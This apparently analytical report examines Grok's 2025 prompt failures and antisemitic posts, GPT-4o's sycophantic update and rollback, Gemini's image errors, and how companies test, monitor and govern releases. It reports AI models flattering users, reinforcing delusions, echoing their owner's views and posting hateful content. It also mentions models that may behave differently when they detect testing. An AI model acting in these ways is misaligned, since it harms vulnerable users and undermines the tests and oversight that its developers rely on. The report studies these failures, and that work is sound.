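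The explanation has gaps, though. xAI has not published its experiments. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, couldn't find the line about offending people anywhere in the published prompt history, so outsiders can't check when xAI used it before or why it was retired. Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references that users had not prompted. According to thezvi, before Grok praised Hitler it gave a milder group of answers suggesting that Jewish executives used Hollywood to spread subversive themes. He doesn't date those answers, but if Grok wrote them before 11 p.m. on July 7, the retired instructions can't have caused them.

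An ablation can also mislead, because it can show that the old lines were necessary without showing that they were enough. If the model gave bad answers only when the old lines, the weekend's edits and its own suggestibility were all present, removing the old lines alone would still stop the bad answers.

The old and new instructions were also very similar. xAI blamed an accident for a line about not being afraid to offend the politically correct, about two days after it had deliberately told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The new, deliberate instruction required evidence for such claims, but both pushed the bot in the same direction.

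### Testing the model

xAI said the cause was independent of the language model underneath Grok. On the same day as that explanation, Musk seemed to say something else. Maginative (2025) quotes his post, in which he said that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both a "woke" chatbot and MechaHitler. He had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The next foundation model, he wrote, should be much better.

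Other people also suspected the model. Musk had explicitly asked for politically incorrect facts to use in training, and the replies included the false claim that second-hand smoke is harmless. thezvi thought fine-tuning was the most likely cause, for lack of a better idea. He mentioned research on "emergent misalignment", in which a model trained to give bad answers in one narrow field, such as insecure computer code, starts behaving badly in general. But he wrote this three days before xAI revealed the retired instructions, so he didn't yet have the best alternative explanation.

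The evidence against a newly retrained model as the cause is fairly strong. By thezvi's account, Grok stayed normal in its private tab while the public bot went wrong. A model shared by both should have misbehaved in both. The Times also found that a business version of Grok, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. xAI could still have put a specially tuned model behind the X bot alone. That might explain the tilt over the weekend, but not why the bot's behavior got so much worse after the July 7 update.

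Musk and xAI can both be right, because they were answering different questions. xAI was explaining what changed on the night of July 7. Musk was complaining about what the model had learned from the internet. That had not changed that night, but it may be why a few lines of text could lead the model to praise Hitler. Musk had offered another explanation on July 9, when he wrote that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. This fits the instruction to reflect the tone of a thread, though it shifts some of the blame to users.

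The retired instructions are the most likely trigger, and the weekend's edits probably made the bot more vulnerable. How much the model contributed is unknown. xAI could find out by running the July 8 threads on the model versions from before and after July 4, with and without the retired instructions, and with and without the weekend's edits, in all eight combinations. The company said it simulated those threads when it tested its repair, so it should have the material.

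### Why prompt review would not have caught the July update

After the May incident, xAI promised that no employee would be able to modify the prompt without review. The July update left the prompt files unchanged but altered code that fed extra instructions to the bot, so comparing the published prompt with the approved one would not have revealed the problem. Neumann and colleagues write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" for the July episode, but the company gave that explanation for the May incident and never claimed that the July update was unauthorized.

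A review therefore has to cover the complete text the model receives after all the software has added its parts. One simple safeguard is to save that text for a sample of requests and automatically compare it with the approved version, which would immediately reveal any extra paragraph.

xAI said that it normally tests changes to the X bot before release, including its special system prompt, against a range of the personas found on X. It did not say whether the July 7 update went through those tests. Engineers may have treated it as routine maintenance. Even if they did test it, an ordinary sample could easily have missed the fault. Suppose that one test thread in 100 is hateful, and that the altered bot gives an offensive reply in a fifth of those. With invented rates like these, 60 randomly chosen threads have only about an 11% chance of showing the problem (1 − 0.998^60). Twenty threads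 chosen because they are hateful would have a 99% chance.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

Grok 4 had a different problem. Willison told the Associated Press that users could ask it a pointed question on a controversial topic and watch it search X for what Musk had said, as part of its research. According to The Decoder, it didn't do this with harmless questions, such as which type of mango is best.

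Grok 4's system prompt called for sources that represented all sides of a contentious topic and contained no instruction to consult Musk. Willison attributed the searches for Musk's views to the model's knowledge that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar account on July 15, saying that when a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then looked for what the company or Musk might have said so that it could align with them.

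Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. The July 8 posts had become search results about Grok, and reversing the code update could not change that.

xAI fixed both problems with more instructions. Willison (2025) quotes the new lines. Besides the one against relying on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, there was an instruction that web pages and posts on X could not be trusted on questions about Grok's own identity, behavior or preferences, and xAI later extended the instruction to avoid searching in such cases by adding "even when asked". MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* points out that the prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, as long as they were well substantiated.

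xAI handled this change in a more orderly way than the others, announcing it, giving its reasons and publishing the wording. But the instruction masks a tendency that remains in the model, and developers who use Grok 4 with their own prompts presumably don't get the new lines. xAI did not publish test results showing how well the fix worked.

### Changes that a prompt log does not record

Even a complete and accurate log of prompts would leave some changes in behavior unexplained. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same questions about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and to the first message pressing it for one. Grok 4.3 was more willing to answer conservatives. According to the study, the data show a change between releases but not the reason for it.

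The problem extends beyond Grok. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked chatbots every day for a month to judge the actions of US administrations. On five days between September 15 and 21, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 became markedly more neutral. The share of actions it rated as having no material long-run effect rose from at most 2.5% to 8% in one setting and 14% in the other. Anthropic's published prompt for the model had not changed since July 24, and the researchers do not know the cause.

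Repeated measurement can reveal what a log doesn't record, and it may also detect deliberate steering. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a method for auditing ideological bias and tests it on Grok 4's published prompt and on a copy the researchers rewrote to favor a conservative Christian worldview. The paper reports that the method carried over from short artificial prompts to this long, real one. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of prompts.

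### Who could have refused

| Change | Who made it | Who reviewed it | What xAI did not disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: ignore some sources | An unnamed former OpenAI employee, according to Babuschkin | Nobody, according to Babuschkin | Whether any rule required a review |
| May 14: "white genocide" | Unknown | Nobody; xAI says the review was bypassed | The wording, the author, the motive and the method |
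| July 4 weekend: public prompt | Unknown | Unknown | Who approved the lines and whether anyone tested them |
| July 7: retired instructions | Unknown | Unknown | Who wrote the update, and why the old instructions were still in the code |
| July 15: Grok 4 fix | Unknown | Unknown | Whether tests showed that it worked |

The February incident is the clearest ownership gap of the three, because no one appears to have had the job of checking prompt edits. In May, xAI had reviewers who had the right to refuse the edit but no practical way to stop it. In July, both groups of reviewers may have missed the problem with the July 7 update because prompt reviewers never saw the code and code reviewers had no reason to think about antisemitism, but this is a guess, since xAI has not described its teams.

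The edits over the July 4 weekend, by contrast, look like a deliberate decision, made in public after Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". WUSF (2025), introducing an interview about the Times investigation, describes how quickly such complaints could take effect. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns.

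Change control is designed to stop an employee from acting alone. It does much less when the instruction comes from the owner, and Musk says he also spent hours working on the system prompt. A reviewer at xAI could in theory have asked him to wait for a test run, but there is no public record that anyone did.

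## Finding a failure after launch, undoing it and testing for it

The reviews before release missed or dismissed the fault at all three companies. After release, the damage depended on how soon somebody noticed the fault and how fast the company could undo the change.

| | Gemini's images of people | GPT-4o's flattery | Grok's antisemitic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Start of February 2024 | April 24–25, 2025 | About 11 p.m. Pacific on July 7, 2025 |
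| Public complaints | Spread on X on February 21 | Began right after the release | By the morning of July 8 |
| First action | Paused pictures of people on February 22 | Edited the system prompt late on April 27 | Disabled replies on X on July 8 |
| Full fix | Still in progress when Google apologized on February 23 | Rollback from April 28, lasting about 24 hours | Removed the retired instructions and reworked the system around them |
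| Time from release to first action | About three weeks | About three days | 16 hours |
| Who noticed | Users | Some staff before launch, then users | xAI says that it did; users complained the same morning |

Google was slow to find its problem, but it acted within a day once complaints had spread. How quickly each company found its fault depended partly on how easy the fault was to see. Gemini's errors appeared only when users asked for certain kinds of pictures, and other people saw them only if those users posted the results, whereas ChatGPT flattered people in ordinary conversations and Grok posted its answers on X.

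xAI's 16 hours also include a delay after it had noticed. According to Engadget, the company observed the bad answers on the morning of July 8 and began investigating at once. The update had gone live at about 11 p.m. the night before, so 16 hours ended at about 3 p.m. If "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon, Grok went on replying for another three to nine hours.

### How much of the alarm came from users

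Users found Gemini's faults and all of Grok's earlier ones. Raghavan thanked users for their feedback and did not mention any warning from Google's own monitoring. Only xAI, in its July account, claimed to have noticed a fault first, and it did not say whether staff, software or angry posts on X had alerted it.

GPT-4o is a mixed case. OpenAI says it spent the two days after the release watching early usage and "internal signals, including user feedback", and that by Sunday the problem was clear. It doesn't say what the other signals were. Usage figures and thumbs ratings had favored this version in the A/B test, so they probably didn't change its mind. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's most vocal users hated the update and complained immediately. These users cared enough to write down what was wrong, whereas the A/B test had collected ratings from a small group.

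OpenAI also had an earlier warning from users. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the Times that this put the behavior "on our radar". But the company was still not searching users' conversations for distress, so it could not tell whether the senders were a few unusual people or part of a much larger group.

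OpenAI's staff already knew about the danger. In about 2020, before ChatGPT existed, its policy researchers looked closely at Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to create chatbot friends. One of them, Gretchen Krueger, tested how the underlying model answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

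### Patching, rolling back and switching off

A company that discovers a bad release can edit the live instructions, restore an older version or switch the feature off. OpenAI did the first two in April 2025.

A prompt patch is the fastest fix, but it doesn't change the model itself. OpenAI credited its Sunday-night edit only with mitigating much of the harm. OpenAI's later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for that model, states that system prompts are easy to modify but have "a more limited impact" on answers than changes in post-training. A patch written in a hurry also gets little testing.

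A rollback removes whatever the new version added, good and bad, and it works only if the older version is sound. OpenAI's rollback took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

Switching a feature off is the surest remedy, and it suits features that a company can separate from the rest of the product. Google could stop Gemini from drawing people and leave everything else running. xAI could stop Grok's public replies while people went on using it privately. OpenAI couldn't do this in April because ChatGPT's personality is in every answer. Switching a feature off also removes its harmless uses, so a teacher who wanted a picture of a family at a picnic lost the feature along with people asking for pictures of medieval kings.

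OpenAI has since added a fourth method. The company's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes moving sensitive conversations from the model they began with to a safer one. Other users see no change, but the method depends on software that can detect sensitive conversations.

### The version OpenAI went back to

On the Monday after the release, the teams that work on ChatGPT met in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find the cause. They had already decided to roll back from HH, the flattering version, to GG, which the company had released in late March.

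GG was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. But it had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose them by going back further. In its first public statement, OpenAI told users that they now had an earlier version "with more balanced behavior". GG may well have been more balanced than HH, but OpenAI did not mention there that GG was also somewhat sycophantic.

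There is a case for OpenAI's decision to go back only as far as GG. The company needed a replacement within a day, and an older version would have had its own unmeasured faults. Going back one more version might not have been enough. The emails to Altman arrived in March and GG came out late that month, so at least some of the senders were probably talking to an earlier version.

The weakness in the decision is that OpenAI had scores for mathematics and coding but no deployment test for sycophancy, so nobody could say how much flattery users would have to accept in return for the gains in those skills. OpenAI had just got a similar choice wrong with HH.

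OpenAI does seem to have tried to restrain GG. The GPT-5 card states that the company rolled back the new version "and also adjusted the system prompt for the model that remained in production." If that model was GG, hundreds of millions of people were using a flattering model with an adjusted system prompt, and OpenAI itself says such adjustments have limited effect.

GPT-4o stayed the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine people who were hospitalized and three who died. The reporters describe these cases as running through the spring and summer, but HH was available for less than a week, so it can't explain most of them. The rollback ended the public embarrassment but probably did much less for people already spending hours a day with a chatbot that agreed with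 them.

### A release in stages

OpenAI completed the April release in two days and then spent two days watching it. In a staged release, a company gives the update to a small share of users, watches for problems, and widens the release only if nothing looks wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a small share would be many people. The last column assumes that the update seriously harms one user in 1,000, which is an invented rate.

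| Stage | People with the update | People harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 million | 5,000 |
| 10% | 50 million | 50,000 |
| Everyone | 500 million | 500,000 |

Stopping at the first stage would spare 99% of the people at risk. A week at 1% of users and another at 10% would have delayed better coding answers by two weeks, which seems acceptable for a company that made five major updates of this kind in a year.

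A staged release helps only if the company knows what to look for. The A/B test was already a small stage, and HH passed it. Complaints are also less useful at a small scale. If 20,000 people would complain about a flattering update that everyone had, only about 200 would complain at the 1% stage, and their posts could easily get lost among the usual complaints about ChatGPT. Friends still on the old version would not see what they meant. A staged release therefore makes the company's own monitoring more important, because it removes much of the public outcry that has revealed problems so far.

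That monitoring is difficult for rare harms. In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of distress. The last column shows its percentages applied to the 800 million weekly users that ChatGPT had by then.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.2 million |
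| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added up. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improve, explaining that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

An example with invented detection rates shows how this affects a staged release. Suppose that 0.07% of the 5 million people at the 1% stage, or 3,500, show signs of psychosis or mania under the old version. The company's software catches 90% of them (3,150) and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else (about 24,980). Only about one in nine flagged people actually shows these signs.

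Suppose the update raises the true number by 10%, to 3,850, and the company compares this group with 5 million people who still have the old version. The software flags about 28,130 people in the old group and 28,445 in the new one. The difference of about 315 is only 1.3 times what chance typically produces, so the company would have no good reason to stop. Without the false alarms, the rise would be obvious, at roughly four times the typical chance variation. Removing them would require staff to read conversations from more than 56,000 flagged people, which would take far longer than a weekend.

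### How OpenAI scores flattery and dependence

OpenAI first published sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had each model respond to conversations that resembled real use and scored each answer for sycophancy, where lower is better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI did not explain the scale, so 0.145 doesn't necessarily mean that 14.5% of answers were flattering. It also did not publish a score for HH, which would have shown most clearly whether the test works.

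OpenAI also scored a random sample of answers from early A/B tests on real traffic. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This is better evidence than the fixed test because people were asking their own questions.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal while training GPT-5. That is a reasonable way to remove flattery, but it makes the test results weaker evidence if the same kind of grader produced them. Training would then remove only the kinds of flattery that the grader recognizes, and the model would score well on the test despite the flattery that remained. OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether training and testing used different graders.

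Emotional reliance is harder to define, since many people return to a chatbot for good reasons. OpenAI distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. If someone tells ChatGPT that they prefer talking to it to talking to people, the model should respond kindly and encourage them to connect with other people.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model on tests of this kind. The share of acceptable answers rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance, and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania. An earlier OpenAI post, *Helping people when they need it most*, reported that GPT-5 cut poor answers in mental health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. Both can be true, but users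 in August would hardly have expected the improved model to fail nearly three quarters of a harder mental health test two months later.

The measured improvement is partly due to OpenAI building the tests around cases where its existing models were giving poor answers. Suppose two models each answer 10% of difficult conversations badly, and their failures are unrelated. If engineers build a test from 1,000 conversations that the first model got wrong, the first model scores zero and the second scores about 90%, although neither is better than the other.

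OpenAI's other evidence suggests that much of the gain was real. The company estimated that in live traffic the October version gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory answers on mental health and about 80% fewer on emotional reliance than the August version. Psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed more than 1,800 answers found that the October version gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o on mental health, 52% fewer on self-harm and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. These improvements are substantial, though smaller than those in the automated scores.

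An automated score of 97% means the model nearly always followed OpenAI's written policy. Experts may still dispute whether a particular answer was good, because the clinicians agreed with one another on only 71 to 77% of the answers.

### Releases with lower scores

OpenAI added both tests to its standard pre-release checks. The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did worse on them than the version it replaced, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

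| Share of acceptable answers | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 |

OpenAI called these declines slight, but they look larger as failure rates. The share of bad answers about doubled for mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and roughly quadrupled for emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%. The new model was still far better than the August version, and the questions were deliberately difficult.

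In early measurements on real users, the model appeared to do slightly better on mental health and worse on emotional reliance, but statistical confidence was low because the A/B tests were small and bad answers were rare. OpenAI released the model, which it described as more conversational, and promised to keep investigating.

A month earlier, Turley had declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. No source links that message to the decision on GPT-5.1, but it suggests that people inside OpenAI saw a drawback to the safer model as well as a benefit.

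Another difficulty with the table is that its scores are safe to compare only with others from the same document. In October, OpenAI reported an emotional reliance score of 0.507 for the August model, but in November it reported 0.688 for the same model. The company had said that these tests might evolve, and the difference between the two scores is over four times as large as the decline between the October and November models.

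By April 2026, OpenAI had replaced fixed conversations with simulated ones. A program plays a difficult user and responds to what the model writes. The score is the share of the model's messages that follow policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results for four models.

| Share of messages within policy | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.753 | 0.857 | 0.904 |
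| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.955 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.977 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.937 |

Scores rose sharply over the first three models. The rate of bad messages about self-harm then went from 2.3% for GPT-5.4 to 6.3% for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reported the lower score without commenting on the drop.

Counting messages can also make a long conversation look safer than it is. If each message were an independent draw, a model with a score of 0.981 would have only a 38% chance of writing 50 messages without a bad one (0.981^50). In practice failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make clean conversations more common than this figure suggests. The simulated users are also much harder to handle than most real people. But a family would care about the worst message in a conversation, which the average doesn't show.

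OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety test, including a test of emotional reliance with protections for users under 18. OpenAI tests the model without ChatGPT's filters, so a good score can't come from them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company runs its safety tests, including those for mental health, at the model's lowest reasoning setting because most people use that setting. This is sensible, since the model might do better on the tests if it were allowed to think longer than it does for most users.

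Sycophancy has become less visible in these reports. The GPT-5 card had a section on it with scores. The contents of the GPT-5.5 card list no such section, and there is none among OpenAI's first nine sections on Astra, although both have sections on simulated mental health conversations. Tests of emotional reliance cover some sycophantic behavior, but not the case of a person who asks about a cereal cafe and gets gushing praise, since that person is neither in crisis nor attached to the chatbot.

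That gap mattered in October 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter answers with less flattery. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that answers to health questions became about 12% shorter. The new version made more factual errors than the one it replaced on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on MentalHealthBench, OpenAI's test of mental health situations, fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The new score has a standard error of about 0.97. If the old score's was similar, the drop is a little over twice what chance would typically produce, so it is probably real.

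The German site Mixed, cited by Infobae, pointed out that OpenAI had published no comparison of flattery before and after the update. Users can see what the update took away, but they have to trust OpenAI about its benefits.

### What people outside OpenAI found

Independent tests mostly show that newer models are better. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and tailoring advice to the condition. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told the Times that GPT-5 could not pick up harmful patterns over a longer conversation. The MIT lab that had studied ChatGPT's heavy users with OpenAI found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises, but it still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

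Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, describes two later studies but gives no scores for either. Researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. The article also reports OpenAI's claim that its newer models follow policy in about 99% of answers in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

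Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* summarizes a Stanford study published in Science in March 2026. The researchers gave personal dilemmas to 11 models, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that the models sided with the person asking 49% more often than humans did. If people took the asker's side in 40 cases out of 100, the models would do so in about 60. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

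That result is a problem for any company that hopes its users will report flattery. The users who complained in April 2025 were reacting to extreme flattery. A model that sides with people 50% more often than a friend would may never provoke an outcry, and an A/B test would probably favor it. Comparing the model's answers with human answers is therefore more useful than asking for user ratings, because the comparison doesn't depend on whether the user enjoyed the answer.

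### Testing in both directions

Gemini's failure came from overcorrecting one fault into its opposite. A company that tests only for the original fault will miss this, so generic and historical prompts need separate scores. Google would also need to count refusals, because an app that refused to draw anyone would otherwise appear to make no errors.

Raghavan promised "extensive testing" before Google let Gemini generate pictures of people again, but he didn't name the tests or say what results would be good enough. He also wrote that he couldn't promise Gemini would never produce embarrassing or offensive results, only that Google would act whenever it identified a problem. Detecting problems after launch is therefore part of Google's plan, and in February 2024 that had taken three weeks.

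For Astra, OpenAI measured how often the model gave unsafe answers and how often it refused harmless requests, and reported improvement on both. A similar pair of tests for flattery would also check that a model doesn't become cold or contradict people who are right. Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend, and by mid-October 2025 Altman was promising a friendlier ChatGPT.

### Long conversations and launch decisions

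Long conversations remain the hardest thing to test. In October 2025, OpenAI built a set of long test conversations from real situations where its models were likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addresses danger that becomes clear only over time. It describes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which a separate model writes so that ChatGPT can take them into account in a later chat. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

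OpenAI did not give the starting rates in that post. A 50% improvement could take a model from 30% to 45% or from 60% to 90%, and 45% would still be alarming. The summaries also cover only self-harm and harm to others. ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that his new mathematical formula would break the internet, and the summaries would not help someone like him.

Another weakness of simulated users is that a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The quoted passage doesn't tie the finding to mental health conversations, where this awareness may matter less. But a program that plays a distressed person for 50 messages has to be convincing throughout.

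It is still unclear whether any of these scores can stop a release. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to let behavior block launches, and for Astra it introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely. Those tests check whether a model might exceed its authority or break into other systems. OpenAI also runs tests on emotional reliance and mental health and publishes the results, including embarrassing ones, but it released both GPT-5.1 Instant and the October version of GPT-6 Luna with lower scores than the models they replaced.

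OpenAI may still have a limit that both models met, but the GPT-5.1 report doesn't name one. At these scores, a small difference in the limit would have decided the launch. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.945 for emotional reliance, so it would have failed with a minimum of 0.95 and passed with one of 0.94.

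## What Google and OpenAI changed in their rules and teams

After their failures, Google and OpenAI rewrote some of their launch rules and moved teams within their companies. A launch rule determines which test results or judgments can hold back a release, but it works only if somebody applies it. A reporting line determines who manages the people making those judgments, sets their priorities and hears their warnings first. A company can change one without changing the other. For example, OpenAI could let a bad sycophancy score block a launch without giving anyone a new manager, or it could move the people who write the sycophancy tests without giving the score any effect on launches.

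Outsiders can check a launch rule against later releases, but a new reporting line is harder to judge because most of its effects happen in meetings. The table lists the main changes at Google and OpenAI and whether each company publicly tied each change to its failure.

| Date | Change | Rule or reporting line | Did the company tie it to the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Google promises better launch processes, guidelines and tests | Mostly rules | Yes |
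| April 2024 | Google standardizes launch requirements for AI features and moves responsible-AI researchers into Google DeepMind | Both | No |
| August 2024 | Gemini starts drawing people again after new tests | Rules | No |
| October 2024 | The Gemini app team joins Google DeepMind | Reporting line | No |
| May 2025 | OpenAI promises to let behavior problems block a launch | Rule | Yes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI's Model Behavior team joins Post Training | Reporting line | Not known |
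| October 2025 | OpenAI sets up an expert council on well-being | Neither, since the council only advises | Not known |
| July 2026 | OpenAI puts its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety | Reporting line | No |

### Pichai's promises

On the evening of February 27, 2024, four days after Raghavan's apology, Pichai wrote to Google's employees about Gemini. The news site Semafor published the full memo in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024), and Google confirmed it. By then people were complaining about Gemini's pictures and also its text, including an answer that equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Hitler's.

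Pichai wrote that some of Gemini's responses had offended users and shown bias, and that Google "got it wrong". He promised that Google would review what had happened and fix it "at scale", with structural changes, updated product guidelines, improved launch processes, robust evaluations and red teaming, and technical recommendations. He gave no dates, named nobody responsible for these changes, and set no targets for Gemini. Almost any later reorganization could therefore count as a "structural change", so it makes more sense to ask which changes would have prevented the fault.

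SiliconANGLE (2024), relaying a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, wrote that Google let Gemini draw people only after multiple internal reviews, but had not tested all the ways the feature might go wrong. That understates the lapse, because no company can test everything, and Google had failed to try even a prompt as obvious as "medieval British king". If the report is right, Google's reviewers approved the feature, so adding another approval would have done little unless the new reviewer also had better tests. Of Pichai's promises, the ones about evaluations and red teaming addressed the fault most directly.

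### Google's reorganizations in 2024

That April, Pichai announced in a note to staff, *Building for our AI future*, that the responsible-AI teams in Google's Research division would move to Google DeepMind, which builds the company's models. He also wrote that Google had "recently moved" other responsibility teams into its central Trust and Safety team, where it was investing more in testing AI. He expected these moves to create "clearer responsibility and accountability at every level".

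The move to Trust and Safety was probably not a response to the failure. WIRED reported in January, before Gemini's image feature existed, that Google was splitting up Gennai's Responsible Innovation team, most of which went to Trust and Safety. The move to DeepMind could be one of the structural changes Pichai promised in February, but he did not mention Gemini's pictures in his note, which Google introduced as one about "velocity and execution".

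It is also doubtful that the move to DeepMind would have prevented the fault. Raghavan had blamed the historical errors on how Google tuned the feature inside the app, and Albergotti likewise thought the problem lay in the guardrails on top of the model. The move brought the responsible-AI researchers closer to the people who trained the models, but not to the people who built and tuned the Gemini app, who still worked in Raghavan's Knowledge and Information group in April 2024.

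The rules in the same note addressed the failure more directly. Google was standardizing its launch requirements for AI-powered features and spending more on red teaming and on evaluations to help ensure that responses were "accurate and responsive to our users' prompts". Gemini had inaccurately drawn a Black Nazi soldier and had been unresponsive when it refused to draw a white veterinarian, so the failure probably influenced this wording, though Pichai did not say so. He also did not say what the requirements were or who could waive them.

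Gemini started generating images of people again in late August 2024, six months after the pause. Google's *New in Gemini* announced an early version for paying subscribers, starting in English. Google said it had made technical improvements and had worked on "improved evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and clear product principles". This work corresponds to three of Pichai's promises, and the announcement is the best public evidence that Google carried them out. The announcement does not mention the February failure, but SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Google had disabled the feature because it generated historically inaccurate images.

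One of Google's stated principles was that users remain in control and can tell Gemini what to change in a picture. This resembles Mitchell's advice to honor what the user intends, and it would resolve the case of the white veterinarian. It doesn't establish what Gemini should draw when the user expresses no preference, which was the hard part of the original specification. Google published no test scores with the announcement, but starting with subscribers was a sensible precaution because a mistake would have reached fewer people.

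In October 2024, Google moved the Gemini app team under Sissie Hsiao into DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis led. This was probably the most relevant of the reorganizations, because it gave the people who tuned the app and the people who trained the models a common manager. Before the move, they probably had no common manager below Pichai. Hassabis could now settle any disagreement between the two groups about whether the model or the app was responsible for Gemini's refusals. Pichai's stated reasons were better feedback loops, faster deployment of new models in the app and more efficient post-training, and he did not mention preventing errors. His note also announced that Raghavan would give up his group to become Google's chief technologist, which Pichai described as Raghavan's own decision.

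Google continued in this direction in 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind from Hassabis. *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, by Pichai and Hassabis, lists his responsibilities as Gemini model development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Their messages to staff do not mention the responsible-AI researchers who had moved to DeepMind two years earlier. Google declined to answer questions about DeepMind's structural changes and its staff's concerns, according to Reuters' *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*.

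### OpenAI's promise to block launches

OpenAI was more specific than Google. On May 2, 2025, a week after it finished releasing the flattering update, OpenAI promised to "explicitly approve model behavior for each launch". Its safety review would formally treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

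This rule reverses the reasoning behind the April launch, when users' approval outweighed testers' doubts. OpenAI also made smaller promises to give hands-on review more weight in final decisions, improve its offline and A/B tests, and check more closely whether its models followed the Model Spec. It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It planned to let interested users try updates early and give feedback, but only "in some cases".

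In its rule on blocking launches, OpenAI did not say which team or person would approve a model's behavior. It placed the approval within the safety review but did not give a vote to Model Behavior, where the people who knew most about personality worked. OpenAI also used both "consider" and "blocking" in the rule. It could consider an objection and still launch, and it did not explain how strong a qualitative signal had to be before it would block the launch instead.

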